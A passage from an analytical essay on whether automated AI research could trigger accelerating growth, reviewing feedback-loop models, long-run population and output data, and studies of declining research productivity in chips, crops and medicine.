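AI may also be better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each uses half the total compute and AI improves only one, the total can fall by at most half. Other improvements have low limits. For example, a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip, can at most double in efficiency if it already runs at 50 percent of the maximum. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI starts helping with the new bottleneck.

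Compute could be one such bottleneck, since better algorithms may need more of it to be useful. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality beyond the level of compute adds nothing. If compute is 100, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. Forethought acknowledges a related problem with estimating r from past data. Researchers kept getting more compute, and at each new scale they may have found easy improvements that nobody had looked for. Those would run out sooner if hardware were fixed. But more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware could run more experiments.

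### Several loops at once

Feedback loops that are too weak to produce super-exponential growth separately may produce it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research fields, in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. It also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

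In a made-up example, software and chips both have λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the slow case in the table. Each time one of them doubles, the pace of its own improvement is multiplied by 2^0.8. A constant growth rate would need 2^1, so each technology's growth rate would fall if it were left alone. Now suppose that a doubling of either one also multiplies the pace of the other's improvement by 2^0.3. If both double, each improves 2^1.1 times as fast as before, so their growth rates rise. Starting from 12 months, successive doublings would take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, compared with 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months for each technology alone.

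The general condition has the same form. A square table lists how strongly each technology or input speeds up every other one, and growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. In the example, it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with 5 percent automation in other fields, led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not overturn this result as long as AI took over tasks quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, because the 100-day project above shows how little a strong loop achieves if the set of automated tasks stays the same.

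The loops also run at very different speeds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements, but if they are roughly right, chip production is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration. It requires people or robots to build factories, which would probably take years. The software loop could run much faster and so matters most for a take-off lasting months, although it is the least likely of the three to sustain acceleration.

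Trammell and Korinek reach a similar ranking in their review of research on how AI would affect the economy if it could perform essentially all work. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

Rival companies can form a network too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a research community that can become self-amplifying when its members share improvements, even if no single member is self-amplifying. The two-technology example also applies if we replace software and chips with two companies that learn from each other. Hanson expected leaks to keep rivals close together, and in this model leaks can also speed up the whole field. If so, a company could truthfully report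 that its own loop was too weak to run away, even though the industry's loop was already strong enough to do so.

### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation has no upper limit on useful research labour. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take a little over two hours. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers work on it, because they have to find an improvement, put it in place and test it, probably several times.

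In Trammell's model, useful research effort is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. A good simulator of the factory would raise the limit by letting engineers test many changes at once, and so would software that coordinates large teams of AI agents. But developing these tools also takes research.

If the limit on useful researchers rises as fast as their number, the standard result still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth can still explode, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. In the simple model, when the limit binds and doubles p times for each doubling of A, growth accelerates only if p times r is above 1. If r is 1.5, p must be more than two-thirds.

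This weakens one of the main arguments for an intelligence explosion, which infers r from how much faster algorithms have improved than research inputs have grown. With fixed inputs, an explosion would still require an r above 1, but that would no longer be sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually mattered more in the past than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, historical data contain little information about p.

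AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal when machines take over research. But he points out that copies tend to share biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work.

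Even with perfect coordination, some steps must happen in order. In a training run, some calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make a single run shorter.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

In the equations so far, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a better model before that model can help develop the next one. Ord includes this delay, called the generation time, in the mathematics and finds that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

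If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If the improvements instead arrive once a year, so that each year's A is the previous year's A plus its square, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. A grows very fast but is finite in every year. This holds for any rule for the size of the gains, provided that each gain is finite and each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of rounds can then happen before any given date.

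Ord then lets the generation time change from one trip to the next. He proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity. Suppose the trips take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about faster computers. A then passes every finite level within one year, even if each trip adds only one unit. If the nth trip instead takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if A is squared on every trip.

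In the standard continuous model, where the rate of improvement is A raised to some power, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends partly on the choice of a power. If dA/dt = A·log A instead, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. In continuous time, such cases occupy a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that ends in a singularity. With a minimum generation time, no super-exponential growth reaches a singularity, so Ord considers very fast growth without one to be the default.

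A minimum generation time seems very likely. An AI might improve its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training a model, takes months, and Ord thinks developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

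Forethought is more optimistic that training time can keep falling. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. By Ord's theorem, repeatedly shortening the runs would lead to a singularity only if they shrank quickly enough, and any minimum length would rule one out.

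But growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, each generation of AI might be twice as capable as the last, with the first taking 12 months to build and each later one taking 30 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Growth would then be super-exponential for about three years before settling into an ordinary exponential with monthly doublings, or about a 4,000-fold increase every year. Ord expects a path of roughly this shape, with growth eventually levelling off as AI approaches some ceiling. He also notes that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year. His theorem is therefore a strong reason to doubt models that predict infinite growth by a particular date, but only weak evidence against a fast take-off.

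### What A measures

In most of these models A is efficiency, and a higher A means more copies of the same researcher. Ord says this models a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. It is less clearly a lower bound if useful research runs into problems that extra copies can't solve.

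An acceleration in A might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the first kind. AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, but much more slowly at tasks where it's hard to say what a good result is.

Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100 percent reliability, although the system may still be unable to do harder work. He has the same worry about the time horizon published by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. An infinite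 time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, which are mostly routine computer work.

Growth rates can also keep rising without leading to a singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent in the first month and 20 percent in the second, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, it would be about 310 times its original level after a year. The curve would never reach infinity, but by most definitions this would be an intelligence explosion.

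We can't tell from measurements over a limited period how a loop will end, because λ, β and the generation time may all change later. We may not even be able to tell which side of the threshold the loop is on. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The first four doublings then take 46.6 months if r is 1.05 and 49.6 months if r is 0.95. The continuous model goes to infinity in the first case and slows down forever in the second, but after about four years the two differ by only three months. Current measures of AI progress are probably too noisy to detect that difference.

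## The long-run record of economic and scientific growth

Estimates of world population and output go back more than ten thousand years, much further than any measure of AI progress. Humanity is a kind of learner. People found better ways to grow food, make tools and pass on knowledge, and those findings helped support the people who made the next ones. If this loop speeds up discovery, long-run growth should show some sign of it.

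### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop using two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Any number of people can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it has used up any gain in food. Better technology therefore increases the population without raising living standards.

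Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05 percent a year, one of 200 million will grow by 0.1 percent. Growth is then super-exponential because the number of inventors rises, even though nobody in the model gets better at inventing.

Kremer's population estimates go back a million years, and the growth rates in them do rise:

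| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | less than 0.00073% | at least 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.59% | 117 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 to 1990 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people went with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher.

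Kremer tested the model on regions that had lost contact with one another. Modern countries would be a poor test because ideas cross borders, so a country with a small population, such as Belgium, can use technology from everywhere. The regions he compared were separated around 10,000 BC, when the last ice age ended and rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If the model is right, the larger regions, which presumably started with more people, should have developed faster.

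| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, larger landmasses had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

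If population had no effect on technology, the five regions would fall in this order only one time in 120. But a larger land mass probably also has more species worth domesticating and a wider range of climates, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of his own estimate.

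### One curve or several

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes much the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with sharp changes between them. In his preferred model, world output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years once the transition to industry is complete. Each new mode of growth starts as a small part of the old economy and grows at its own pace until it dominates.

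Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for a simple hyperbola that went to infinity in 2004. But his curve has eight adjustable numbers, several more than the hyperbola, so it should fit better whether or not the growth modes are real. It has also predicted later growth poorly. In Hanson's model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, by which time output should have been doubling about every 13 years, but the last doubling before 2019 took 19 years.

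That figure comes from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman fitted one super-exponential curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation, the growth rate rises with output raised to some power, while random shocks such as plagues and wars push the economy off its path and affect everything that follows. The best-fitting power is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

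Roodman then simulated history 10,000 times from the same starting point. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit. Chance could still matter a lot. In a smaller batch of twenty simulations, output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others.

Starting from 2019 instead, the median simulation goes to infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. The range is narrow partly because the calculation assumes the equation is correct. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop working at some point, perhaps because new ideas take time to spread or because the economy depletes natural resources. In one version of his model with natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses.

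Roodman also tested whether his equation could predict each data point from the ones before it. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier data to the fit, and all four values since 1990 were low. The economy therefore grew faster in the nineteenth century than the equation predicted and more slowly in recent decades, which is some evidence for Hanson's view that growth changes in steps.

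### What the early figures are worth

Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that most of the data from before modern times is too unreliable to support any of these curves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The output series aren't an independent check, because economists calculated early output from population. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, started from much the same population estimates as Kremer and estimated early incomes from population growth. Roodman's first data point is 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person.

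Whether population growth accelerated after AD 1 can depend on the population estimate for that one year. Kremer's main series has 170 million people in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth accelerates from an average of 0.037 percent a year over the ten thousand years before AD 1 to 0.061 percent over the next fifteen hundred. Kremer also prints estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose middle values are 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those values and the same starting population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, growth slows from 0.043 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.035 percent after it.

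Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the data at least as well as a long acceleration. When he fitted a curve like Roodman's to population before 1700, the power came out between −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means ordinary exponential growth. Adding the modern data makes the power clearly positive, but a single step up in the growth rate would also produce a positive power.

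He also argues for separate eras because growth seems to have worked differently in each. Among foragers, much of it may have come from human evolution. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and accumulated draft animals. Industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Even the surge in population after 1500 may owe a lot to the lucky arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

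Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly attacking Kremer's strict version, in which the growth rate is exactly proportional to size (a power of 1), and that any power above zero still gives super-exponential growth. That is true, but Garfinkel's range for the power before 1700 also includes zero.

Christiano, commenting on the same post, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But he pointed out that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence for the series. He noted that the most reliable data, from 1500 onwards, shows clear acceleration. Garfinkel replied that one transition lasting several centuries would look much the same.

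I think Garfinkel is right about the early data.

Both sides accept that growth sped up a great deal between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century. They disagree mainly about whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years before that.

Whether past growth followed one curve or several matters less for forecasting than it might seem. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in modes, growth in the current mode may be slower than an accelerating curve would suggest, but a much faster mode could follow. Hanson estimated that output might double every one to three weeks in the next mode, but he based this on only three earlier changes of pace, one of which was measured by comparing the growth of animal brains with that of the human economy. Christiano summarized what history implies about a coming acceleration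 as "maybe, maybe not".

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, although a 1960 model had projected an infinite population in November 2026. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, but AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that over the last half-century output also fell far behind its long-term accelerating trend.

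Kremer argues that rising incomes ended the feedback loop between technology and population. People can have only so many children, so once technology improved faster than population could grow, people became richer. At first, higher incomes meant more surviving children. Later, parents' time became more valuable, they spent more on education, and they had smaller families. Better technology still raised output, but the extra output no longer increased the population.

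If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation, a steadily growing population produces only steady growth in technology. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that this could explain why income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years in the most advanced economies. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* concludes that the lack of acceleration since 1880 is what we should expect from such models. The same models give super-exponential growth if extra output leads to extra people.

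Smaller families can't be the whole explanation. In Kremer's simplest model, the pace of technological progress depends on the size of the population, however slowly it is growing. World population rose from 3 billion in 1960 to 5.3 billion in 1990, so technology should have been improving about three-quarters faster in 1990 than in 1960. Productivity growth instead stayed flat or fell. The model matches the modern record only if it also includes diminishing returns, which rapid population growth could have hidden in earlier centuries.

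### Counting scientific papers

Science might be a better place to look for acceleration, since most people in a farming economy did no research. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was taking about a century to double. He wondered whether science was the fast-growing part of the farming economy that later became the industrial economy.

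The journal counts come from Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the measurement of science. InfoStory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) quotes his 1961 explanation that each advance leads to new ones at "a reasonably constant birth rate". This describes a feedback loop in discovery with a constant growth rate.

Price warned that this expansion would not last because the world would run out of money and talent for research. But *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024) describes how the expansion continued.

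Later measurements differ on whether the growth rate has risen. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted the works that scientific papers cite, grouped by the cited works' year of publication. By this measure, science grew by less than 1 percent a year until the mid-eighteenth century, by 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9 percent up to 2010. Scientists cite recent work more than old work, so the method probably misses more of the early literature and exaggerates the acceleration.

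In 2021 the two researchers and a colleague published a new measurement, which combined publication counts from four databases. The total number of publications had grown by 4.1 percent a year on average since the late seventeenth century, doubling every 17.3 years. Four periods with different growth rates fitted the data much better than a single rate:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
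|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815 to 1882 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Growth was faster after 1815 than before, but the growth rate has not risen steadily. The fastest period was in the nineteenth century. The period that followed was slower and included two world wars and two long depressions.

Publication counts do not measure discovery directly. A paper may report a major result, a minor one or a mistake, and researchers can split one finding across several papers. In an early study, Price found that sudden advances by individual scientists had no significant effect on the normal growth of a subject's literature, so these counts are a poor way to tell whether breakthroughs are coming faster.

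Paper counts also rise because there are more scientists. The world had about 50,000 researchers at the end of the nineteenth century and more than a million by the 1960s, so their number doubled roughly every 15 years, about as fast as the number of journals. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, estimate that 80 to 90 percent of the scientists who have ever lived are alive now.

Price's narrower measures grew more slowly. According to Hanson's summary, "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Over a century, those rates would multiply important discoveries by 32 and engineers by about 1,000. The two figures cover different groups of people, and the first depends on someone's judgment of which discoveries are important. Still, they suggest that the number of people grew much faster than the number of major findings.

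### A loop that ran through people

Better technology increased the population proportionally more in the farming-era loop than it would increase the number of automated AI researchers. If land accounts for about a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, population in his model rises with the cube of technology. A 10 percent improvement then supports about 33 percent more people. In the simple model of automated research, a 10 percent gain in efficiency lets the same chips run only 10 percent more researchers.

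This lowers the threshold for acceleration. If a fixed share of people are inventors, growth in a farming economy accelerates under Jones's equation whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above one-third. For automated research on a fixed stock of chips, the threshold is 1. Human economic growth could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years with an r of 0.5.

The old loop was also slow, because a new inventor took about twenty years to grow up and learn. The population growth rate took about two and a half centuries to rise from roughly 0.3 percent a year in the early 1700s to its peak in 1968. A company with enough compute can copy an AI researcher within hours, so the historical pace is a poor guide to how fast an AI loop could run.

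The long-run record is better evidence about the effect of a growing population than about the separate effect of learners applying their own findings. Growth accelerated over centuries in which the population was also rising. The record contains no comparable period in which the population stayed fixed and better methods alone kept making discovery faster.

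## How research productivity changes within a field

World population and output combine the effects of thousands of technologies, some of which improved quickly and others hardly at all, so progress is easier to compare with effort in one technology at a time. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did this for computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. Their best-known result is that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold.

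### Measuring ideas and researchers

Nobody can count ideas directly, so Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from their effects. They define ideas so that a constant flow produces constant percentage growth. An idea that fits 1 percent more transistors on a chip therefore counts the same whether the chip has a thousand transistors or a billion.

Researchers are also hard to count. Laboratories spend money on equipment as well as salaries, and the thousandth person hired may be less able than the first. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If that income is $100,000, a firm that spends $10 million on research has 100 "effective" researchers, however it divides the money between equipment and salaries. Less able researchers should earn less and so add less to the total, but this adjustment works only if pay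 reflects ability.

With these two measures, they could test the common assumption in growth theory that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. If that were true, research productivity would stay flat, and doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. To measure the effort behind this, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 chip-equipment makers. They used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned chips. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold.

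Suppose the industry had 100 researchers in 1971. Doubling transistor counts took them two years, or 200 researcher-years of work. In 2014 a doubling still took two years, but 1,800 researchers were working on it, so it took 3,600 researcher-years. Between those years, the number of researchers doubled about once a decade, while transistor counts doubled about five times a decade.

If research productivity had stayed constant, 1,800 researchers would have doubled the transistor count every six weeks. If the industry had kept only its original 100 researchers, progress would have slowed. Using Jones's equation and the study's figure for how quickly chip ideas got harder to find (a β of about 0.2), we can estimate that the count would have doubled about ten times in those 43 years, instead of 21 or 22. The tenth doubling would have taken seven and a half years. Chips would have ended up with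 about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, rather than about three million times as many.

The size of the fall depends on which research counts as chip research. Estimates for the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Chip makers also used ideas from other fields, such as materials science. Those ideas would make chip makers' own research look more productive than it was, so they can explain the fall only if their contribution shrank over time.

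### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The 2017 working paper reports similar declines in most of the other fields.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |
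| Cotton | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | down 5.3-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in crops by the harvest per acre, which grew by around 1.5 percent a year. The table includes research on pesticides and weedkillers. When Bloom and colleagues counted only research on better seeds, research productivity fell 52-fold for corn and 3.8-fold for cotton, so cotton is an exception only on the broader count. A report from the OECD finds that better measures of farming technology have also grown more slowly, and that changes in climate or pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

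Medical progress is harder to measure. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has shown little trend, while spending has risen enormously. Thorstad cites an estimate that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Because drug counts give minor and major drugs equal weight, Bloom and colleagues also estimated how many years of life people gained as deaths from a disease fell, and compared that with the number of scientific publications about the disease. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

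These declines were not continuous. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. Drug research was about an eleventh as productive in 2007 as in 1970, but had recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. Ideas in a field can become easier to find for a time, perhaps because of a new method.

The evidence from firms is weaker. Bloom and colleagues treated growth in a firm's sales as a sign of new ideas, and found that research productivity fell about ninefold on average in 469 firms over three decades. But sales can grow for many reasons, and companies often grow fastest when they are young. Nintil, a blog, mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the finding beyond the United States. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) attribute the slowdown in American manufacturing to falling research productivity, since research spending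 kept rising across firms and industries.

Across the economy as a whole, research productivity halved every 13 years. Progress here is measured by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

Research productivity can fall rapidly in a field without unusually steep diminishing returns. It fell faster in chip research than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved much faster. After adjusting for this, Bloom and colleagues found that chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case where productivity clearly declined. They attribute the rapid fall to demand for better chips, which was so strong that companies kept hiring more researchers and used up the easier ideas sooner.

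### Why later findings cost more

In Thorstad's fishing comparison, researchers take the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones for their successors. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists need to work in teams. Jones supported this explanation with evidence that the age at which inventors received their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown.

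Longer training probably accounts for only a small part of the decline. A researcher who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career, whereas productivity in chip research fell by about 94 percent. If the burden of knowledge matters as much as Jones thought, most of its effect must come from specialisation. A project that one person could once finish might now need five, who must also spend time explaining their work to one another. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that the division of science into disciplines makes ideas harder to combine.

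Machines might avoid much of the burden of knowledge, since copies of an AI model start with everything it has learned. But if the easy ideas have run out, machines would have to work on the same hard ones as people.

Some of the decline may have little to do with ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that productivity falls for a while when research expands and draws in people who are less suited to it. Other economists think researchers have too little equipment. If so, adding researchers without more equipment would achieve little. People have the same worry about AI researchers and compute.

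### Percentages or fixed amounts

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Two definitions fit the growth in transistors per chip equally well. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

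Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues were inconsistent. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. For crops, they used percentage growth, although yields have also risen in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary wheat field that starts out yielding 100 bushels an acre. Over forty years, the yield's annual growth slows from 3 percent to 2 percent, while the number of researchers stays the same. The researchers' productivity has fallen by a third in percentage terms but risen by 80 percent in bushels, because the yield is now growing by 5.4 bushels a year instead of 3.

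In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say their main point is that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If rising research effort produces only linear growth, that point is stronger.

Both sides seem right, because they are answering different questions. The percentage measure can't show whether a typical researcher has fewer good ideas than before. But it is the right measure for a feedback loop if a percentage improvement in the technology produces the same percentage increase in research capacity, as in the simple model of automated AI research. We can then ask how much work each doubling takes without deciding what counts as one idea.

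Guzey and colleagues have a stronger case against the figure for the whole economy. Italy's total factor productivity has been flat since 1970, although its real output per person has doubled. It would be strange to conclude that Italy has had no technological progress since then.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately from the growth they lead to by matching American patents to the records of all private US firms with employees from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among the publicly traded firms that earlier studies had relied on, but rose across all firms. A firm that doubled its research spending received about 20 percent more patents around 1977, and nearly 40 percent more by 2016. Patents also continued to predict a firm's productivity growth about as well as before.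 Fort and colleagues suspect that growth is being held back for another reason, possibly because firms now gain less from one another's ideas.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms may have started to patent more of what they find. Fort and colleagues got similar results when they counted only breakthrough patents or only citations from other firms, so increased patenting is less likely to be the whole explanation. Their results are a good reason to distrust conclusions about ideas based on sales or economic growth, but matter less for chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself.

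### The dispute over disruptive research

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined whether new research still replaces older work or mostly builds on it. They scored each paper by looking at later papers that cited it, its references or both. A later paper counts as plus one if it cites only the scored paper, which then seems to have replaced what came before. It counts as minus one if it cites both the scored paper and its references, and zero if it cites only the references. The score is the average of these values, so a paper with six plus ones, two minus ones and two zeros scores 0.4. The average score fell steeply across 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and across 3.9 million patents from 1980 to 2010.

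Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that faulty records cause much of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it, because the database can't link later papers to the missing references. Such entries are more common among older papers, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves, even if science stays the same.

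Park, Leahey and Funk responded in 2025 by analyzing their critics' data with the critics' own method. They still found a significant decline, about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, then reviewed 105 studies of the question and concluded that a large majority show a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk also co-wrote that review, so it is one side's account.

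Many of the 105 studies use citation databases that could share the same faults, so their number is weak evidence against Holst's objection. The studies that do not use citations are stronger evidence. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines by comparing the features of car models or mobile phones.

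In a 2025 study, Petersen and colleagues found almost no trend in the disruptiveness of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, after adjusting for other factors. Wu and colleagues point out that the steepest decline came before 1990. That is a fair reply, but missing references were presumably also most common in those earlier decades. Disruptiveness has probably fallen, but it is much less certain by how much.

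One of the studies found an exception in AI, where research papers became more disruptive after 2014, although another found that AI patents have become less disruptive over the past two decades.

The same inventory includes a study of 41 million papers in which the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly half in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science resembles the chip industry in that a rapidly growing number of researchers produces a constant amount of important work. But disruptiveness is a poor measure of speed, because research that builds closely on earlier work tends to score low even when it improves a technology very quickly.

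### Experience curves

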